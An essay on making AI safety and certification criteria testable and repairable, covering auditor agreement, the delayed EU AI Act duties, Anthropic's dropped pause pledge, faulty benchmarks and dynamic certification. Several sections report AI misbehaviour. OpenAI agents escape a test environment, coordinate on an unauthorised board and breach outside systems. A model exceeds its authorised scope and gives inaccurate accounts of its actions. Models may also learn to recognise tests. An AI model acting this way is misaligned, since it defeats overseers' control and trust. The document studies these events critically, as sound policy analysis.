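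If two equally thorough auditors can apply the same criterion to the same system and reach opposite verdicts, the criterion fails Sifakis's test of objectivity, and a developer can get a certificate by choosing the auditor more likely to approve the system.

Several groups are working on the conditions for such agreement. The nonprofit NTI (2026) has made the comparability of results the first task of its working group on biological evaluations. It stresses that a result describes one configuration of a system, including its tools and safeguards, under one procedure. AISI (2026) reports that a network of government institutes has completed its first guidance on best practices for third-party evaluators. But Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few resources for evaluating AI present evidence that they are usable or effective in practice.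 Auditors may still interpret a shared method differently.

OpenAI's experts and Irregular got different results when they tested Astra's hacking ability. Their findings do not contradict each other, because they used different targets, but a certifier's impression of the model could have depended heavily on which team she had hired.

A direct study would give two auditors the same 20 chatbots, the same criterion and equal time, and keep them from comparing notes. Suppose each passes 16. They agree on 14 passes and 2 failures, and disagree about the other 4, so they agree 80% of the time. That sounds good, but two auditors who each passed 80% of chatbots at random would agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

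κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38.

By this measure, the auditors' agreement is little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect. The researchers should then ask why the two disagreed about those four chatbots. If one auditor counted doubtful answers as dangerous and the other did not, the certifier can fix the marking scheme. If one found a fault that the other missed, the auditors need more time or better training.

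Auditors can also agree because they all miss the same fault, so the researchers should include a few chatbots with planted faults, such as a dose filter that ignores children's weights. OpenAI could start smaller by asking two of its four assessors to examine the same claim separately and publishing both verdicts.

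## What happens when a criterion fails

If the medicines chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5 of every 1,000 conversations and the limit is 1 in 1,000, it fails the criterion, and the developer should repair the chatbot. But the criterion itself is at fault, and the certifier has to repair it, if nobody can measure the rate, if outsiders cannot find out why the limit is 1 in 1,000, or if the graders' answer key contains wrong doses.

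| What went wrong | Possible responses | What would show that the fault is gone |
|---|---|---|
| No obtainable evidence could show that a system fails | Check the company's procedures instead, add safeguards as a precaution, postpone the criterion or drop it | Someone can describe a result that would count as failing |
| Outsiders cannot challenge the criterion | Publish it, allow formal objections, let courts review it | An outsider's objection has changed the criterion or received a reasoned answer |
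| The test measures the wrong thing, or graders mark it wrongly | Repair the test, replace it or withdraw it | The new test catches faults that the old one missed |

### Substitutes for a test

When people cannot test whether a system is safe, they often check whether its maker follows good procedures. An auditor can test this, but, like a certificate for a management system, it does not show how often the system itself fails.

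Taking precautions, as OpenAI did when it treated Astra as possibly Critical, does not make a threshold testable either, but it gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test. Passing a check of its procedures does not give a developer that reason.

### The EU's postponed duties

The AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply to companies from 2 August 2026. That July, EU legislators moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The change was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

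Missing standards were a large part of the reason. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to adopt standards on AI by April 2025. A timetable from the Council of the EU shows that a second request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month companies would have had to comply. The blogger adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and legal requirements that no existing international standard covered.

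The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cite not only the late standards but also late guidance and the late appointment of national authorities. Even if the standards had arrived on time, some providers might have struggled to find an official assessor. Biometric Update reports that by mid-October 2026, neither BSI nor DEKRA, another inspection company, had announced that it had become a notified body, although both were offering assessments of biometric AI.

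Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. A provider that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as it would from a harmonised standard. A provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission could have used this power to end the delay, but according to the recitals, the common specifications were late too.

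The duties could have applied without either. Article 9 already requires providers to set thresholds before testing, so an inspector could have compared a system with its provider's own limit. Standards would mainly have told providers which limits and methods an authority was likely to accept. This matters to a small company that cannot afford to guess wrong. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* cites access to such guidance as one reason for the delay.

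The postponement harms other people, such as job applicants. Suppose software that ranks applicants assesses 1,000 qualified parents a month who took time off to raise children, and wrongly rejects 1 in 20. It would reject 800 of them during the 16-month postponement. If the Act had led the provider to meet a limit of 1 in 50, the software would have rejected 320. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but these applicants cannot yet rely on the Act's testing requirements.

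The delay can also last longer than 16 months. A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the new date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change. After a significant change, the provider must meet all the duties. The provider of a biased ranking tool could therefore avoid the Act's testing requirements by leaving the tool unchanged, and might have to meet them after a redesign that removed the bias.

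Postponing a requirement makes it testable again only if someone uses the time to write the missing criteria. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which first proposed the change, would have tied the dates when companies' duties begin to the availability of standards. Fixed dates are better because companies help write the standards, and under the original proposal slow work could have delayed their own duties.

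CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard for every sector. It will help auditors check how a provider runs its affairs, but it cannot determine how many qualified parents a ranking tool may reject, so the most important criteria still depend on the provider.

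Legislators can write a more testable criterion without waiting for a standard, and the same regulation contains one. It bans the sale of AI systems if generating sexual images of real people without their consent is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. People will argue about which safeguards are "adequate", but an inspector can request such an image several times and see whether the system produces it.

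### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's own danger thresholds, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new policy relies instead on safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

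Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also said that the science of evaluation was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which amounts to admitting that part of its old criterion was hard to test.

Critics thought the company had given up something valuable by dropping fixed thresholds. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* he was concerned that, without them, danger could grow gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. His worry is well founded, because people can argue for months about whether a risk report is alarming enough, whereas crossing a threshold forces a decision on a particular day.

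The old pledge was less firm than it looked, because Anthropic decided which safeguards were adequate. But outsiders could have seen whether the company paused after saying its safeguards fell short. The new condition is harder to check. A developer's lead depends partly on its rivals' unreleased models, so even Anthropic may not know whether it is ahead.

The condition also works badly if every developer adopts it. Suppose two developers are equally advanced, and both know that their models need better safeguards. Each has promised to pause only if it has a significant lead, so neither has to. Anthropic could reply that a pause by only one of them would achieve little, which may be true. But that is a better argument for a shared threshold that binds both than for having no threshold in the meantime.

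Dropping a criterion that nobody can apply is more honest than keeping it for show. But Anthropic could have repaired the pledge by stating which test results would trigger a pause and asking an outside body to judge the safeguards. The roadmaps and reports give critics more to examine, so the rewrite may have helped debate, but Anthropic did not replace the pledge with one whose violation could be shown with evidence.

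### Opening a criterion to debate

When outsiders cannot challenge a criterion, the obvious remedy is to publish it, and a European court has made publication easier to obtain. Two organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, including copyright. The organisations lost in the EU's General Court and appealed.

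On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for them in Case C-588/21 P. IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024) summarises the judgment as holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest requires their disclosure. The same reasoning applies to AI. If a provider that follows a standard is presumed to have obeyed the law, the people whom that law protects should be able to read the standard.

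The standards bodies read the judgment narrowly. CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) points out that the court did not question their copyright. A critic may therefore be free to read an AI standard but not to republish it, which makes it harder to show others exactly what is wrong with a clause.

The ruling also gives access to the criterion but not to the reasons for it. In May 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts drafting the AI standards, and for the agendas and minutes of one of their working groups. The Commission said it did not hold this information. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, alleging that a few large companies dominated the work.

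In its reply, the European Commission described standardisation as a private, market-driven and consensus-based activity. It said that it monitors the work closely, with seven officials registered as observers, and that a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It does not believe it has the power to interfere with the technical content as long as the standards follow the proper procedure and match the law. In a later letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman accepted that the reply clarified several points about this monitoring.

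A committee still needs to give public reasons for its decisions even when officials monitor it closely. If it chose a lenient test for hiring software, a rejected applicant would want to know whether the committee had found the stricter test unworkable or the software's makers had outvoted everyone else. The committee could answer the applicant without exposing individual experts to pressure by publishing minutes that attribute arguments to types of organisation rather than to named people.

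Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a standard the Commission has cited in the Official Journal does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Withdrawal would end the presumption of conformity.

This procedure meets some of Longino's norms well. It gives critics a recognised venue and a public standard in the text of the law. A good objection can change the result. The procedure does poorly on equality, because the applicant who found the fault cannot object herself and has to persuade a government or a majority of the Parliament to do it for her. A rule requiring the Commission to give a reasoned answer to any well-documented objection would help her more, though the Commission would need staff to handle the volume.

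The hurry to finish the AI standards has made criticism less effective. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided they could skip the final vote on a delayed standard if the earlier consultation, called the Enquiry, had a positive outcome. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee will then address comments from the Enquiry in the next version. Providers may therefore rely on a faulty version for years after a critic has correctly identified the fault. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

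The standards bodies call this measure exceptional and temporary, and a negative Enquiry vote can still stop a draft. But they are supplying missing criteria by postponing answers to criticism. They could limit the damage by publishing the unanswered comments with the standard, so that providers, inspectors and courts would know which clauses experts had challenged.

### Repairing a bad test

A test can be public and precise and still give wrong results. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that it abandoned in February 2026. It examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 82 of these (59.4%) had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions.

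OpenAI had picked the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are still 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored only 83.6%, and a higher score could have meant that the model had seen the expected answers in training. Epoch AI, which keeps records of benchmark results, also rated the benchmark flawed in September.

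OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. In July it withdrew that recommendation too, after finding that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Both benchmarks measure whether a model can repair software, not whether it is safe. They matter here mainly because developers use coding tests to judge how far AI could speed up AI research. But a certifier could easily make the same mistake with a safety test, by replacing a discredited set of questions with a newer one that nobody has audited. The certifier should have experts check a random sample of the new questions before relying on them.

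When a test proves faulty, what the certifier should do with the certificates based on it depends on whether the fault made scores too low or too high. If the answer key for the medicines chatbot test marked some safe answers as dangerous, the passes still stand, but she should reconsider the chatbots that failed. If the questions had leaked, she can trust the failures but should suspend the passes until she has retested those chatbots. SWE-bench Verified had both faults, so some scores were too low and others too high, and no single correction could fix them.

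A developer whose system does badly on a test may also be tempted to find fault with the test. The best protection is to publish the alleged faults. If a developer says that 82 questions are wrong, for example, pharmacists or programmers can then read those questions and check the claim.

The car industry had to fix an emissions test because cars behaved differently while being tested. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from two Volkswagen diesels on ordinary roads. The cars had met the American limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted up to 35 times that limit on the road. In September 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen's software detected the laboratory test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it.

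The EU was already preparing an on-road test and began to require it for new types of car in September 2017. Testers drive the car in normal traffic with instruments attached to measure its emissions. This restored testability better than a more elaborate laboratory test would have, because road measurements can expose software that lowers emissions only in the laboratory. The laboratory test remains useful for comparing cars under identical conditions.

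The new test exposed what cars really emitted, but it also required a new pass mark, and regulators set a lenient one. At first, a diesel car could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. The Commission defended the allowance as necessary because measurements were uncertain and manufacturers needed time to adapt. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged it and won in the General Court in 2018. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities were not directly concerned in the legal sense and so could not bring the case. As a result, they could not get a final ruling on the limit itself.

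This problem is harder for AI developers. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive software on purpose, so investigators could look for it, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. A similar remedy is available for a chatbot, since pharmacists can grade its real conversations, but nobody would let a model attack a real power station to find out whether it could.

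### The Hugging Face breach

Accidents sometimes provide evidence that tests did not. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability in a practice environment meant to isolate them. The agents escaped, compromised outsiders' accounts and gained access to Hugging Face's systems, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

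The breach refuted the claims that the agents were isolated from the internet and from one another. It also showed that OpenAI was monitoring them poorly. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI then paused some training, tightened its controls and began rewriting its safety framework. A second escape two months later was a partial test of these changes. On 20 September, an agent in training that OpenAI had meant to work offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

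Isolation had therefore failed again, but OpenAI noticed in minutes instead of a week. The incidents differ in scale, so this comparison does not prove that monitoring had improved by that much, but it suggests two separate criteria. The first is that agents cannot reach anything outside the test, which a single escape refutes. The second is a maximum time between an escape and a shutdown, since an agent that works at the speed of software could do a great deal of damage in two and a half hours. OpenAI could test the second criterion by arranging a harmless escape and timing the response.

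California has sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations. Unlike OpenAI's voluntary assessors, a court can order the company to produce documents and make both sides answer each other's arguments. But lawsuits are slow and come after the harm, so they are a poor substitute for criteria that people can debate beforehand.

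Certifiers cannot assume that every failure will be obvious. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring how their systems perform in use. The European Parliament and Council have removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for these plans, so the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. This gives providers flexibility, but if one company counts every complaint and another counts only confirmed injuries, an authority will not be able to tell from those counts which product is more dangerous.

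### The release that OpenAI stopped

A criterion has worked if it stops a company from doing something it wanted to do. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done.

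In tests, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of its actions more often than its predecessor did. It was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up before finishing a difficult task. These results may be connected, since an agent that keeps working despite obstacles may also keep working despite a restriction. A developer that measured only task completion would have called the new model an improvement.

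The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's criteria can produce a refusal, and the company gave up a product launch because of it. But OpenAI has not said where the bar is, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell below it. The bar is harder to judge because OpenAI had released the earlier Astra, which the UK's AI Security Institute found more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, as Mint notes. Astra's safeguards for users may explain why OpenAI treated it differently, but a published limit on unauthorised actions would have let people check.

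The comparison with a predecessor would also be a weak criterion by itself. Without a fixed maximum, a company that allowed each model to be up to 10% worse than the last could pass every model while the rate of unauthorised actions more than doubled over eight releases (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14).

OpenAI plans to find out why the new model got worse and to keep refining it. Before testing the next version, OpenAI should record the rates that would allow a release. Otherwise, a rival's launch could make a slightly looser standard seem reasonable, and nobody outside the company would know that the standard had changed.

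### Certificates that expire

These repairs all began after something had gone wrong, but a certifier can also plan for failure by stating in advance when a certificate will end. The medicines chatbot's certificate might lapse after a year, or earlier if the developer changes the underlying model, a new edition of the dosing reference book comes out, or parents come to account for more than a tenth of conversations. These conditions are easy to check, and applying them doesn't require anyone to admit a mistake.

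The criteria also need expiry dates, because without them requirements accumulate, as Herley describes. At a yearly review, the certifier could ask whoever supports the herbal warning to show that it still makes a difference, and drop it if nobody can. For protections against rare disasters, such as lifeboats, she should put the burden of proof on those who want to remove them, since a year without a disaster is poor evidence that a protection is useless. California's agency must regularly review its criteria for verifiers, but a duty to review is weaker than an expiry date, because an agency can keep a criterion after reviewing it without giving a reason.

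A year is a long time for a product that changes every week. *Dynamic certification* would adjust permission continuously. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes it as repeatedly revising which uses are approved in which contexts. Regulators approve a few pairs of use and context, learn from how the system performs, and then add or remove pairs. The paper cites the US Food and Drug Administration's procedures for medicines as proof that this can work, but says nobody could apply them directly to software.

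*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that regulators might first allow to fly over the countryside in daylight, and later over towns or at night if it has flown safely. If its performance gets worse or a new risk appears, they can restrict or revoke the permission. Before each step, the developer refines a formal model of what the drone should do, tests it in simulation, and then tries it in a controlled real setting, where testers create situations likely to make it fail.

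The medicines chatbot could follow the same path. The certifier would first approve it for adults who ask about their own medicines. To extend the approval to parents, the developer would take version 5, which asks for the child's age and weight, and test it on vague questions from tired parents. The developer could then let a few hundred parents use the chatbot while a pharmacist checked each answer before they saw it. The certifier would approve it for parents in general only after that.

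Bakirtzis and colleagues call for clear thresholds for widening or narrowing permission. Under one possible threshold, pharmacists would grade 3,000 random conversations each month, and the certifier would suspend the certificate if they found 7 or more dangerous answers. If the chatbot's true rate of dangerous answers rose to 3 in 1,000, the chance of suspension would be about 79% in the first month and 96% within two months. A chatbot at half the permitted rate would have only about a 1% chance of being wrongly suspended in a year. For a chatbot exactly at the limit, the chance would be about a third, which gives developers a reason to stay well below the limit.

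The monitoring is expensive because a single chatbot would keep one team of pharmacists busy almost full time. Companies will ask for wider permission far more often than for narrower permission, so the certifier should make suspension automatic and require a decision only to lift it.

Dynamic certification lets regulators learn from early failures, so it works only if those failures are small and permission can be revoked. A drone crash in an empty field is a small failure, and permission for a chatbot on its developer's own servers can be revoked because the developer can switch it off in minutes. Neither condition holds for a model that could help someone make a weapon once thousands of people have downloaded it.
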